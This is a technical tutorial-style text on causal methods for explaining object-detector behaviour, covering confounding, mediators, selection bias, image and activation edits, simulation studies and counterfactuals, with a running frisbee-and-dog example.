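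The researchers tested no ordinary object detectors. The closest models were six object-centric ones, which learn to divide an image into objects. These were tested on rendered scenes, using a graph of lighting, exposure, aperture and a rendering setting. In the preprint, SPAIR and SPACE have the best and most similar scores, and SPACE appears more robust. In the published version, GNM and SPAIR lead with mean IoUs of 57.8% and 57.5%, and SPAIR appears more robust. SPACE falls to 36.1%, and lighting has an effect of 12.4 points on it, compared with 3.1 on SPAIR. The classifier results are the same in both versions, so they deserve more trust than this ranking.

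### Graphs for driving safety

Experts also draw graphs to study what can go wrong in automated driving. The safety standard ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for "triggering conditions", such as glare or heavy rain, that can lead a car to behave dangerously even though no part has failed. Neurohr's procedure for measuring their effects is to draw a graph from the condition to a measure of danger, specify the traffic situations it covers, collect data and estimate the ACE.

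In the example, a car approaches a junction where a cyclist turns left and ignores the car's right of way. Neurohr ran 900 variations in the simulator CARLA, with the detector YOLOv4 processing the images from the car's front camera. The outcome was the car's required acceleration, in practice how hard it had to brake. Parked cars that blocked the view raised this by 2.01 m/s², to 1.82 times its value without them. Low light raised it by 0.85 m/s² compared with bright light. Heavy rain had almost no effect (−0.03 m/s²), which Neurohr attributes to CARLA not implementing the relevant effects of rain.

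A safety engineer might naturally choose required braking as the outcome, but it provides little information about the detector. A parked car can hide the cyclist so completely that no detector could find them. The result for rain also shows that an estimate that is correct for the simulator can be wrong for real roads.

Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, describe a graph that covers the detector's errors themselves. It has three main chains:

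- Fog, rain on the lens and distance reduce contrast, and low contrast leads to missed vehicles.
- Raindrops and hot air blur edges, and blurred edges lead to boxes of the wrong size or in the wrong place.
- Vehicles that overlap in the image lead NMS to delete one of two boxes, so that two vehicles appear as one.

The graph includes numerical limits. For example, a contrast-to-noise ratio below 3 is too low for detection, and a ratio above 6 is normally enough. Fei and colleagues took the structure from technical specifications and an analysis of possible failures, and the probabilities from physics and engineering assumptions, without fitting the model to a dataset. They use it to add realistic errors to a simulation that would otherwise give the car perfect information about its surroundings. As an explanation of any particular detector, the graph is a set of untested hypotheses.

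### Hidden common causes

Suppose the frisbee analyst did not record the weather. Sunshine might bring more dogs to the park and also make frisbees easier to detect. The adjusted effect of +7.5 points would then be partly or wholly due to sunshine.

The best remedy is to record the missing variable, perhaps by looking up the weather on the date of each photograph. FCI can sometimes mark an edge as the result of a hidden common cause, but it does not estimate how much bias that cause creates. Editing the dog into or out of a photograph avoids the problem because the weather in the picture stays the same.

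When none of this is possible, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest version, the hidden cause is either present or absent and changes the detection rate by the same amount with and without a dog. The bias is then:

bias = (change in detection rate due to the hidden cause) × (difference in how often it occurs with and without a dog)

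Among photographs taken at the same distance, if sunshine raises the detection rate by 15 percentage points, it could explain the whole effect only if it were 50 points more common in photographs with dogs than in photographs without them, for example 80% compared with 30%. If it raises the rate by 30 points, a difference of 25 points would be enough.

The analyst can judge whether such figures are plausible by comparing them with a known confounder, here distance. Averaged over photographs with and without dogs, the detection rate is 47.5 points higher for near shots than for far shots. Near shots are also 60 percentage points less common among photographs with dogs. Multiplying these two differences gives −28.5 points, which is the difference between the raw and adjusted effects. A hidden cause about a quarter as strong as distance could therefore produce the full +7.5 points. The calculation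 cannot show whether such a cause exists, so the analyst also needs information about the parks and cameras.

### Adjusting for too much

Analysts sometimes try to prevent confounding by adjusting for every variable they have. This biases the estimate of a cause's total effect if one of the variables is a mediator, which lies on a path from the cause to the outcome. For example, a dog that catches a frisbee also covers part of it, which makes the frisbee harder to detect. If the analyst compares only frisbees with the same visible area, the estimate of the dog's effect leaves this out.

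Comparing only pictures in which the frisbee is half hidden may introduce a new bias. If there is no dog in the picture, something else must be in front of the frisbee, such as a hand or a bush. We are then comparing frisbees behind dogs with frisbees behind other things, and one may be easier to detect than the other.

The remedy is to use the graph to choose what to adjust for, leaving out anything that the dog affects. This works only if the arrows point the right way. A photographer might step back because a dog has run into view, and independence tests may be unable to rule this out (see the section on learning graphs). If that were the only link between dog and distance, distance would be a mediator, and the raw figure of −21 points would be the correct total effect of a dog's arrival, including the photographer's reaction. An engineer who wants to explain the detector would still need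 the dog's effect at a fixed distance, which remains +7.5 points.

The matched comparison of simulated pedestrians is similarly ambiguous. Gannamaneni and colleagues matched on pixel count and box area, which depend on the figure as well as its distance. If figure 9 were a small child, the model might detect it less well because it is small, and matching on size would remove that effect. The near-zero gap shows that figure 9 has little disadvantage beyond what its size, position and visibility explain.

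### Mismeasured variables

Errors in measuring a confounder can undo most of the adjustment for it. The correct adjusted effect of the dog is +7.5 points. If the analyst judged distance by eye and put a random 5% of the 1,000 photographs in the wrong distance group, the adjusted effect would be about zero on average. With 20% in the wrong group, it would be −13.5 points. These errors mix near and far shots within each group, so part of the confounding remains. Broad groups leave some confounding even when every label is right, as with the frisbee sizes earlier, but finer groups contain fewer photographs.

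Errors can also affect the variable whose effect the analyst wants to know. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to label properties of objects such as a pedestrian's age or clothing. Because CLIP makes mistakes, they derived a correction for the error rate of the model under test:

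true error rate = [e₁ · q₀ − e₀ · (1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here e₁ is the error rate among objects that CLIP labelled as having the property, and q₁ is the share of those labels that are correct. Likewise, e₀ and q₀ are the error rate and the share of correct labels for objects that CLIP labelled as lacking the property.

In an invented example, a detector misses 38% of frisbees in pictures labelled "dog" and 24% in pictures labelled "no dog". Checking by hand shows that 90% of the "dog" labels and 80% of the "no dog" labels are right. The corrected miss rate with a dog is (0.38 × 0.8 − 0.24 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 40%. The same calculation for pictures without a dog gives 20%. The labelling errors had reduced the difference from 20 percentage points to 14.

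The correction assumes that, among pictures that contain a dog, the detector's miss rate is the same whether or not CLIP detected the dog, and likewise for pictures without one. The researchers' experiments showed that this kind of assumption sometimes fails, as it would if CLIP and the detector both made more errors on dark photographs. The full formula has extra terms for this, but estimating them requires many more hand-made labels. If CLIP's labels are no better than chance, q₁ + q₀ equals 1 and the formula breaks down.

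### Missing objects and missing photographs

An analysis that includes only detected objects selects on the outcome. Suppose three frisbees would score 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 without a dog, and a dog adds 0.10 to each score. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector returns two frisbees without the dog (mean score 0.60) and all three with it (mean score 0.65). The dog's effect appears to be 0.05, half its true size, because the lowest-scoring frisbee is included only when the dog is present.

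Gannamaneni and colleagues made this kind of selection by keeping only pedestrians with an IoU above 0. If the model completely missed figure 23 more often than the others, the true gap would be larger than the one they report. Bayzidi and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating recall over all annotated pedestrians within 50 metres.

The standard remedy is to start from the annotated objects, but this fails for objects that the annotators also missed. It also leaves out false positives, which have no annotated object. An analyst can study false positives by counting them per image.

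Selection can occur before the data reach the analyst, because people choose what to photograph. Suppose a frisbee in the park is either clear or half hidden, a dog is either present or absent, and all four combinations are equally common. The detector finds 90% of clear frisbees and 50% of half-hidden ones, whether or not a dog is present. But people photograph a half-hidden frisbee only when there is a dog. The detection rate is then 70% in photographs with dogs and 90% in those without, so the dog seems to lower the detection rate by 20 points.

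A fixed camera that takes a picture every minute would remove this bias. With existing photographs, an analyst who knows how likely each situation was to be photographed can give more weight to the under-represented ones. Weighting cannot make up for situations that nobody photographed. Drenkow and colleagues point out that published datasets often exclude difficult imaging conditions, so these datasets may have this gap too.

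The analyst could also adjust for whether the frisbee is clear. Among clear frisbees, the detection rate is 90% with and without a dog, which correctly indicates that the dog has no effect. The effect can't be estimated among half-hidden frisbees because every photograph of one includes a dog.

### Combinations that never occur

The last difficulty is a lack of overlap. The back-door formula requires a detection rate for each value of the cause in every group, and some groups may contain only one value. A park that bans dogs, for example, may provide no photographs with dogs.

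The analyst can drop these groups, much as the matched comparison of pedestrians discarded pairs that were too far apart. The estimate then applies only to the remaining situations, which a report should describe. The dog may have a different effect in the dropped situations.

Another option is to use a statistical model to predict results for combinations of factors missing from the data. The random forest in the audit by Drenkow and colleagues returns a prediction for any combination, without any indication of whether that combination was absent from its training data. A forest roughly repeats the result for the most similar cases in its training data, while a linear model extends a straight line. Missing combinations probably mattered little in the ten simulated collections, since five factors with three severities each have only 243 combinations and each collection had 50,000 images.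 But the bird attributes that Sani and colleagues used had far more possible combinations than there were photographs.

An analyst who trusts neither option can calculate bounds. If a tenth of the photographs come from a beach where every picture has a dog, the detection rate there without a dog is unknown and could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The adjusted average without a dog then has a range of 10 points. That is wider than the 7.5-point effect in the frisbee example, so the bounds might not show whether the dog raises or lowers the detection rate. To narrow them, the analyst needs pictures of the beach without a dog, either new photographs or existing ones with the dogs edited out.

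## Changing the scene and running the detector again

An analyst who has no pictures of the beach without a dog can make some by painting the dog out of existing photographs. The analyst can also paste a dog into a photograph. In either case, the analyst runs the same detector on the original and edited versions and compares the results.

### What an edit measures

In the 1,000 park photographs of the last section, most dogs appeared in far shots. Suppose the analyst tosses a coin for each photograph and edits the photograph to contain a dog if the coin lands heads and no dog if it lands tails. The camera's distance doesn't affect the coin, so far shots make up about half of each group. The two groups are also similar in weather, lens and any other confounder, recorded or not. The coin has replaced every arrow into "dog", as do(dog = x) requires. The difference in detection rates between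 the groups therefore estimates the ACE without any adjustment.

The analyst can also make both versions of every photograph and run the detector on each. Distance and weather are then identical in the two versions, whereas choosing one version per photograph by coin flip would balance them only on average. Randomizing is still useful for choices the analyst would otherwise make by eye. If the analyst pastes big dogs into one kind of park and small dogs into another because they look right there, the dog's size is confounded with the park.

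Random assignment doesn't make the edit itself clean, however. The comparison measures the effect of everything that the edit changed:

change in score = effect of the dog + effect of the editing artefacts

If the software leaves a smooth patch of grass where the dog stood, that artefact appears in every edited photograph. Editing another thousand photographs makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this error.

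Different edits also measure different things.

| Edit | Example | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Paint out the dog and fill the gap with grass | Whether the dog's presence matters |
| Replace | Put a bag where the dog was | Whether it matters that the thing is a dog |
| Move | Slide the dog to the edge of the picture | Whether the dog's position matters |
| Vary gradually | Enlarge the dog in ten steps | How the score changes between the extremes |

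A dog could matter in the first comparison and not in the second, if any large object next to a frisbee raises its score.

### Early experiments on photographs

A study of unedited photographs shows what editing adds. In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) trained a YOLOv8 detector to find six kinds of emergency vehicle and tested it on four sets of 43 photographs. The detector found 34 of 54 vehicles (63%) in an ordinary set, 25 of 45 (56%) in photographs with people, 40 of 48 (83%) in those with buildings, and 38 of 58 (66%) in those with both. They conclude that buildings contributed greatly to correct detections.

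But the four sets contain different photographs, and a fire engine in front of a building may also be closer, better lit or alone in the frame. The ordinary set probably contained buildings too, because they were common in the training pictures. The samples are also small, so the 20-point advantage has a margin of error of about 17 points even if every vehicle counts as an independent case. Painting the buildings out of the same 43 photographs would have been a much better test.

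In *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, Nemes and Jordan (2018) made 80 copies of a set of 5,000 images, one for each COCO class. In each copy, they painted every object of that class grey within its annotated outline, but left pixels belonging to objects of other classes unchanged. They ran Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 on all 80 copies. The table gives the share of the original AP that remained.

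| Object to detect | Class painted grey | Faster R-CNN (%) | YOLOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | Dog | 96.1 | 95.7 |
| Frisbee | Person | 84.4 | 74.1 |
| Frisbee | Frisbee | 40.8 | 66.4 |
| Snowboard | Person | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Toothbrush | Person | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Toothbrush | Toothbrush | 59.8 | 58.0 |
| Bear | Bear | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Nine of the ten classes that Faster R-CNN detected best, all but the frisbee, hardly depended on other classes. Painting over any other class changed their AP by less than 3%. Toothbrushes, which both detectors found poorly to begin with, depended more on the people around them than on their own colour and texture.

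Painting an object grey does not always hide it from the detector, as shown by the rows where the painted class is also the class being detected. AP for a hidden object should fall to nearly zero, as it did for bears, but YOLOv2 kept two thirds of its AP on grey frisbees, which are still disc-shaped. A grey dog likewise keeps its outline, so 96.1% may understate how much the dogs mattered. People also take up more of most pictures than dogs do, so some of the difference between the two may come from the amount of grey paint. Nemes and Jordan report no comparison with an equal area of grey elsewhere. Finally, the frisbee figure covers all frisbees, including those that never had a dog nearby.

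Pasting an object in has other problems. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at many positions in a picture of a living room. A version of Faster R-CNN sometimes missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. Cups and books elsewhere in the room also disappeared from the detector's output, even when the elephant did not touch them.

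To see how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detections with those from the original image and averaged the overlap of the matched boxes, counting a missing or additional box as zero but allowing one extra box for the pasted object. The average fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. This dropped to 6.7% when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of any original detection, and to 4.5% when they excluded every position where it covered any part of one. Most of the disturbance therefore seems to have come from the pasted object hiding things, rather than from its presence alone.

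Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. One is that the cut-out's sharp edges are unlike anything in the training photographs. The detector may also react to an unlikely pair of objects, although the disturbances occurred even when the researchers copied an object to a new place in its own photograph. A third possibility is a chain reaction through NMS. If the pasted object hides object A, A's box no longer suppresses the box of its neighbour B, which can then suppress a third box farther away. But this chain starts with a hidden object, so it poorly explains the 4.5%.

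The researchers edited an image to find out why YOLOv3 had labelled a half-hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the bounding box left the label unchanged, but blacking out everything except the cat changed it to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The first error therefore came from pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat, though changing pixels outside the box could also cause an error.

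Dreyer and colleagues reported that the detector missed the frisbee after the dog was removed by inpainting, a third kind of edit. Inpainting leaves no grey silhouette or pasted outline, but it can leave repeated texture or the dog's shadow. A single missed frisbee cannot show whether the dog's absence or some trace of the edit caused the miss.

### New backgrounds and positions

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) provides the largest recent set of edits made for detectors. The researchers started from 4,952 COCO photographs and tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and three transformer-based models (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). All five recognise a fixed list of classes, so the results may not carry over to detectors like Grounding DINO, which is not limited to such a list.

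In one group of edits, the researchers cut out a single object, filled the hole with an inpainting model, and put the object back rotated, smaller, larger or in a different place. They counted misses in two ways. The first count covers only the edited object and is the better measure of what the edit did to it. The second covers every annotated object in the image and is closer to what a user would notice. These are the average changes in misses over the five detectors:

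| Edit | Edited object only | All objects in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk | +106.2% | +21.7% |
| Rotated | +93.5% | +8.3% |
| Moved | +16.4% | +3.7% |
| Enlarged | −8.5% | +0.4% |

A summary table in the paper prints the 16.4% with a minus sign, but the figures for the individual detectors average to an increase. The second column is smaller mainly because untouched objects dilute the effect.

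Moving an object changes its context and preserves the object, which is how Zlotnikov and colleagues describe all four edits. But shrinking an object also removes detail, and turning a giraffe on its side produces a view of a giraffe that the detector has hardly ever been trained on. The 16.4% for moving the object is therefore the best estimate here of the effect of context alone, though the effect varies widely between detectors, from none on YOLO26 to 40.7% more misses for Faster R-CNN. The estimate also applies only to the 1,355 images with enough empty space to move the object.

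The researchers also cut out and pasted the enlarged objects, yet the detectors missed fewer of them. Artefacts at the pasted edges are therefore unlikely to explain why misses doubled for the shrunken objects, unless the larger size more than made up for the damage from pasting.

Performance fell sharply when objects were rotated by 45 and 90 degrees, partly recovered near 180, and fell again towards 270. Several steps are therefore better than two, because a test that only turned objects upside down would have made rotation look much less harmful than it is.

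The other group of edits changed the background but kept all the annotated objects, so a frisbee pictured with a dog still appeared with the dog on a plain blue background. Plain colours raised misses by 13.3% on average, smooth gradients by 19.6% and blotchy low-frequency noise by 32.4%. The noise contains no more information about the scene than the plain colour does, so the difference between them must come from the noise itself disturbing the detectors rather than from lost context.

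For natural backgrounds, the researchers used 1,079 photographs with a single annotated object and pasted each object onto 30 scenes without detectable objects. They ordered the scenes by how well they suit the object, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log[P(object, scene) / (P(object) · P(scene))] / −log P(object, scene)

The value is 0 if the object and the type of scene occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive, up to 1, if they occur together more often. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers ran another detector on about 1.8 million pictures of places. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

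Misses rose by between 90% for Deformable DETR and 227% for Faster R-CNN. These increases are relative, so a detector that originally missed 10% of the objects would miss 33% after a 227% rise. False positives fell by 33% to 61%, no doubt partly because the new scenes had so little to detect.

Context may not explain all of this effect, because the default edit also changes the object slightly. It trims the object's outline, softens its edge, shifts its brightness by up to 15% to match the new scene, and blurs it a little. The researchers repeated the experiment with five versions of the edit, from raw copy-and-paste to heavy blending. The relation between NPMI and misses kept its shape, although its size varied, so it is unlikely that one particular blending step created the pattern. But all five versions place an object photographed in one scene's light into a different scene, and none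 can correct the direction of a shadow or the height of the camera.

In a second control, the researchers ordered the scenes by the similarity of the letters in two phrases, such as "a photo of a dog in a park" and "a photo of a dog", which has nothing to do with what the pictures show. As expected, misses did not rise or fall along this scale, but they were still 40% to 126% higher than in the original photographs. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from replacing the background at all, whatever the new scene is. The cause could be the loss of familiar context, artefacts from pasting, or both. The increases of 90% to 227% are larger partly because averaging evenly along the NPMI scale gives rare, extreme pairings more weight. When the researchers ordered scenes by how often COCO captions mention them with the object, the change in misses ranged from −15% to +23%, so the size of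 the effect depends heavily on which scenes an experimenter picks.

The researchers also tested the detector on unedited COCO photographs. They labelled the scene in each one and sorted 36,335 objects into fifths by NPMI. Compared with the middle fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower in the least suitable scenes and 6% to 14% lower in the most suitable ones. These photographs have no pasted edges, but other factors can confound the results. For example, a cup in a kitchen suits its scene well but may also be small and surrounded by other crockery. Edited and unedited pictures are open to different errors, so their agreement on unsuitable scenes is better evidence for an effect of context than either result alone. The drop in very suitable scenes is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that a pasted object doesn't match the precise light and scale the detector has learned for such scenes, but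 that does not account for the drop in unedited photographs, which have no pasted objects.

They also retrained YOLO with about 11,000 edited images added to its training set. On ordinary photographs, AP rose by 1.1% to 2.6%, depending on the kind of edit, and misses fell by 9% to 21%. The detector also returned 22% to 36% more boxes, so it may have found some of the previously missed objects only because it was returning more boxes overall.

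### Lost candidates or lower scores

A new background could make the detector miss an object by lowering the score of a well-placed box or by leaving the object without one. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They counted an object as having a candidate if the detector produced at least one box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a score of at least 0.01, far below their detection threshold of 0.25. They then measured how the new background changed the share of objects with a candidate and, for objects that had one in both versions of the image, the best candidate's score.

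| Fit between object and new scene | Objects with a candidate | Score of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Best fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

The paper concludes that unfamiliar backgrounds mostly prevent candidates from forming and hardly affect confidence. The pattern is similar for shrunken objects (−7.7% for candidates and −1.2% for confidence). But the conclusion is too broad, because the two changes are nearly equal for rotation (−1.6% and −1.4%) and gradients (−4.7% and −4.1%), and for plain colours confidence fell slightly more than the number of candidates.

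Even for natural backgrounds, the cut-off of 0.01 affects the result. Suppose an object's best box scored 0.30 in the original photograph and 0.005 in the edited one. The detector still puts a box in the right place, but this method counts the candidate as lost and leaves the object out of the average score. The average then covers only objects whose scores stayed above the cut-off, which is the same selection problem as studying only the detected frisbees. Many of the "lost" candidates could resemble most of the misses that Miller and colleagues traced, where the detector had a well-placed box but scored it as background. An analyst could check this by recording every box before applying any cut-off, if the detector makes those boxes available.

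### Editing the network instead of the picture

Some researchers change the network's activations instead of the image. This avoids pasted edges and invented grass, but it can put the network into a state that no photograph would produce.

Dreyer and colleagues measured the 6% fall in the raw frisbee score in an experiment of this type, setting YOLOv6's channels for dogs to zero. Scores stayed stable in images without dogs, so general damage to the detector is an unlikely explanation. Switching off channels for people had stronger effects in some pictures, where switching off three was enough to make the detector miss a surfboard.

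They also checked whether they had correctly identified the channels that respond to background. For each channel, they calculated the share of its contribution to a detection that came from outside the object's box. They then changed the backgrounds of 60 detections in eight ways, using noise, grey or random colours at full or half strength, and measured how much each channel's contribution changed. The two measures correlated at 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. This supports the labels "background" and "object", but it does not show that a channel responds to dogs rather than, say, brown fur.

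Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, trained a two-stage detector on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which annotators have labelled every pixel. They then set the network's early features to zero wherever the picture showed road, and separately wherever it showed sky. Zeroing the road features eliminated far more detections than zeroing the sky features, especially of small vehicles, and they conclude that the detector associates vehicles with roads.

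The sky is a poor comparison, though, because cars rarely touch it, whereas they do touch the road. Features just below a car depend partly on the car's own pixels, so switching them off also removes some information about the car. The loss would be greater for small vehicles, which is what the researchers found. To separate the effect of the road from the effect of being next to the car, they could have switched off an equal area of pavement beside parked cars, or road far from any vehicle.

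The drop rate for a pair, such as car and road, is the number of detections that change divided by the number of annotated objects. Rescaling these rates is meant to show which background each object depends on most. A high rescaled rate does not necessarily mean that many detections change. In one set of rendered street scenes, buildings had the strongest link to cars after rescaling, but switching the buildings off affected only 3% of the cars.

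In a later paper, *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025), the same three researchers, Son, Almutairi and Kusari, placed the road users from Cityscapes photographs in front of randomly chosen backgrounds. They suspected that detectors pick up context when a pooling step merges neighbouring features from the object and the background. They changed the network to use mask pooling, which averages object and background features separately. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5.

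| Detector | Original streets | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-50 with mask pooling | 73.6 | 59.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.9 | 9.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with mask pooling | 54.7 | 43.8 |

Random backgrounds lowered the ordinary ResNet-50 detector's score by 22 points and the modified one's by 14. The experiment cannot show how much of this difference comes from keeping background features out and how much comes from having each object's location, because mask pooling needs the true outline of every object, at test time as well as in training. When the researchers enlarged the outlines by about 10%, the modified detector's score on the original streets fell from 73.6 to 65.6, about the same as the ordinary detector's. With outlines about 20% too large, it fell to 53.8.

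They also multiplied the background features by factors from 0.5 to 2.75, in steps of 0.25. These small steps keep the network closer to its normal state than setting the features to zero would, and they can show whether an effect grows steadily or appears only at extreme values.

### Simulated scenes

A simulator stores a scene as a list of objects, positions and weather settings, and draws the picture from the list. An experimenter can replace a car with a bicycle, keep everything else fixed, and draw the picture again. The bicycle casts the correct shadow and hides only what is behind it, removing the car leaves no gap to fill in, and the simulator records where every object is.

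*Causal Scene BERT* uses this to search in CARLA for a detector's weaknesses without starting from a list of suspected ones. It describes each scene as a sequence of numbers, with ten for the weather, five for the camera, fifteen for the car carrying the camera and seventeen for each other road user.

1. Have the language model, which had learned to fill gaps in such sequences, replace one item, such as the type of one vehicle.
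2. Draw the new scene and run the detector on it.
3. Score each scene by multiplying the confidence of every returned box by its IoU with the best-matching object, and averaging over the boxes.
4. After 10,000 edits, group them by type and count how often the score was at least 0.2 worse with the new value. (An edit away from that value counted too, if it improved the score by as much.)

The language model is meant to keep the scenes realistic. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with new values drawn at random. The table shows how often each vehicle type occurred with a large loss.

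| Vehicle | Chosen by the model (%) | Chosen at random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| Gazelle bicycle | 18.9 | 18.7 |
| Cross bicycle | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| Cybertruck | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Cola truck | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Citroën C3 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Mercedes | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Dark, cloudy weather (19.4%) and cars that faced the camera (15%) also ranked high, though with only 36 and 20 edits.

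Bicycles appear as the main problem in both columns. The researchers prefer the first because random values produce more unlikely scenes and more large losses overall (13.2% of edits compared with 10.2%). But for the first column, the language model chooses a value that fits the rest of the scene, so it may put bicycles into different kinds of scene from those that get a Mercedes. Random assignment would help prevent such differences. They can confound a comparison between bicycles and Mercedes, though not a comparison of one scene before and after its edit.

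Another weakness of the score is that it averages only over the boxes that the detector returned, so a bicycle that the detector misses completely doesn't lower it. For example, if two cars in a scene score 0.9 and 0.5, and the second is replaced with a bicycle that the detector misses, the average rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

The researchers tested the ranking by building new sets of scenes full of each suspected cause of error. The detector did very badly on bicycles and poorly on the two car rotations, as predicted. It did much worse on the Cybertruck than on the Cola truck, although the search had found little difference between them (6 of 94 edits and 12 of 198). It did well in dark, cloudy weather, which the search had ranked near the top. A high rank based on a few dozen edits therefore justifies only a second test.

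Retraining gave the most practical result. With the original training set of 10,000 scenes, AP for the bicycles was below 30. Adding scenes with bicycles raised AP above 50, while adding scenes that the detector had found difficult for any reason raised it to at most 43. On ordinary scenes, 250 extra examples from the difficult groups helped as much as 20,000 extra ordinary ones. The search therefore found useful training data, but bicycles were rare in the original scenes, and someone who counted the vehicles might also have decided to add more bicycles.

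A bicycle that replaces a car is smaller, has a different shape and may reveal another vehicle that the car was hiding. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences matters. They also tried a second edit after the first. Dark, cloudy weather followed by a change to a Kawasaki motorcycle caused a large loss in 62.5% of 72 cases. They could not explain why such pairs of edits were so harmful, but they suggest that the language model's second choices may already have drifted away from realistic scenes.

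Results from a simulator may not carry over to photographs. A "Diamondback bicycle" is one digital model, and its particular texture may cause the detector's errors. In this study, the detector had also learned from simulated pictures, so its weaknesses partly reflect how many bicycles those pictures contained. Simulated weather may lack the effects that make real weather difficult, as Neurohr suspected of CARLA's rain. The boxes treated as true can also be wrong. CARLA's usual method often failed for partly hidden objects, so the researchers wrote their own rules, which dropped objects that were too small, too distant or more than 80% hidden. Large vehicles still caused labelling problems, which may explain some of the Cybertruck's poor results.

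An engineer can check the most important findings from simulation by repeating a few of the edits on photographs. Pasted edges in the photographs and simulated textures in the rendered scenes are different faults, so an effect with the same direction and a similar size in both settings is unlikely to come from either fault.

### When the dog covers part of the frisbee

Suppose a dog is about to catch a frisbee, and its head hides 30% of the disc. The detector gives the frisbee a score of 0.58. The analyst erases the dog, has an inpainting model complete the frisbee, and gets a score of 0.66. The dog seems to lower the score by 0.08, so the detector apparently doesn't treat dogs as a sign of frisbees.

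This conclusion could be wrong, because erasing the dog changed both the context and the occlusion. Two more edits separate them. In one, the analyst moves the dog aside so that it no longer covers the frisbee. In the other, a bag of the same size takes the dog's place and hides the same part of the disc. (All the scores are invented.)

| | 30% of the frisbee hidden | Whole frisbee visible |
|---|---|---|
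| Dog in the picture | 0.58 (original) | 0.74 (dog moved aside) |
| No dog in the picture | 0.49 (bag in the dog's place) | 0.66 (dog erased) |

Within each column, the dog raises the score by 0.09 when part of the frisbee is hidden and by 0.08 when it is not. Within each row, hiding part of the frisbee lowers the score by 0.16 with the dog and by 0.17 without it. The detector does use the dog as evidence, but the dog's head hides part of the frisbee, which lowers the score more than the dog's presence raises it. The original comparison showed only the sum of the two effects, +0.08 and −0.16, which is −0.08.

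Each edited cell has its own artefacts. A bag is also context, because a detector might have learned to associate bags with picnics and picnics with frisbees. The analyst can try several neutral objects, such as a bush, a cardboard box and a plain grey shape, and check whether the score depends on the choice. The dog's new position may also affect the score, so the dog should stay as close to the frisbee as possible without covering it.

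Erasing an equal area elsewhere shows how much the inpainting itself changes the score. The analyst erases a patch of grass with the dog's size and shape, at about the same distance from the frisbee, and lets the software fill it with more grass. If the score falls from 0.58 to 0.56, the edit itself lowers the score by about 0.02. With a perfect edit, the picture without the dog would then have scored about 0.68, and the dog's total effect would be −0.10 instead of −0.08. This assumes that filling in grass lowers the score equally in both places. Repeating the test at twenty positions gives a range of score changes, and an effect of the dog that lies inside that range could be an artefact.

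The original photograph is the only cell without any editing, so comparing it with the other three mixes the effects of editing with those of changing the scene. For a better comparison, the analyst can cut out the dog, fill the hole and paste the same dog back where it was. Any fall in the score from the original to this version comes from cutting and blending. The other edited versions share most of that fall, so it largely cancels in comparisons between them.

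The cell with the completed frisbee is the least reliable because the software had to generate 30% of the disc. It might draw a cleaner rim than the real one, which would raise the score. The analyst can avoid this problem by starting with photographs that show the whole frisbee and adding a dog or a bag, either in front of the disc or beside it. Every visible part of the frisbee in all four versions then comes from the original photograph.

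## Counterfactual explanations of a single detection

The edited versions of the half-hidden frisbee were meant to show what the detector would have done with this scene if the dog had not been in it. This is a counterfactual question, and an average effect can't answer it because a dog's presence may affect the detection of some frisbees more than others. A structural causal model gives the question an exact meaning.

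### Infer, intervene, predict

Suppose a detector's score for a frisbee follows this equation:

```
score = 0.30 + 0.25·dog − 0.20·far + u
```

Here dog and far are each 1 or 0, and u stands for everything else about the picture, such as its light and blur. The numbers are invented. A photograph taken from afar with a dog in it scores 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector returns the frisbee. We can find the result without the dog in three steps.

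1. Infer the noise term (abduction). The known terms add up to 0.35, so u must be 0.20.
2. Intervene (action). Set dog to 0. In the frisbee graph the dog does not affect the camera's distance, so far stays at 1.
3. Predict. The new score is 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.30, and the detector misses the frisbee.

The first step makes the answer specific to this frisbee. A distant frisbee with no dog and an average u of 0 scores 0.10, but this one would have scored 0.30 because the counterfactual keeps the good lighting.

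The answer also depends on the graph. If the photographer had stepped back because the dog ran into view, removing the dog would have changed far to 0 as well. The score would then be 0.50, which just reaches the threshold, and the detector would still have found the frisbee.

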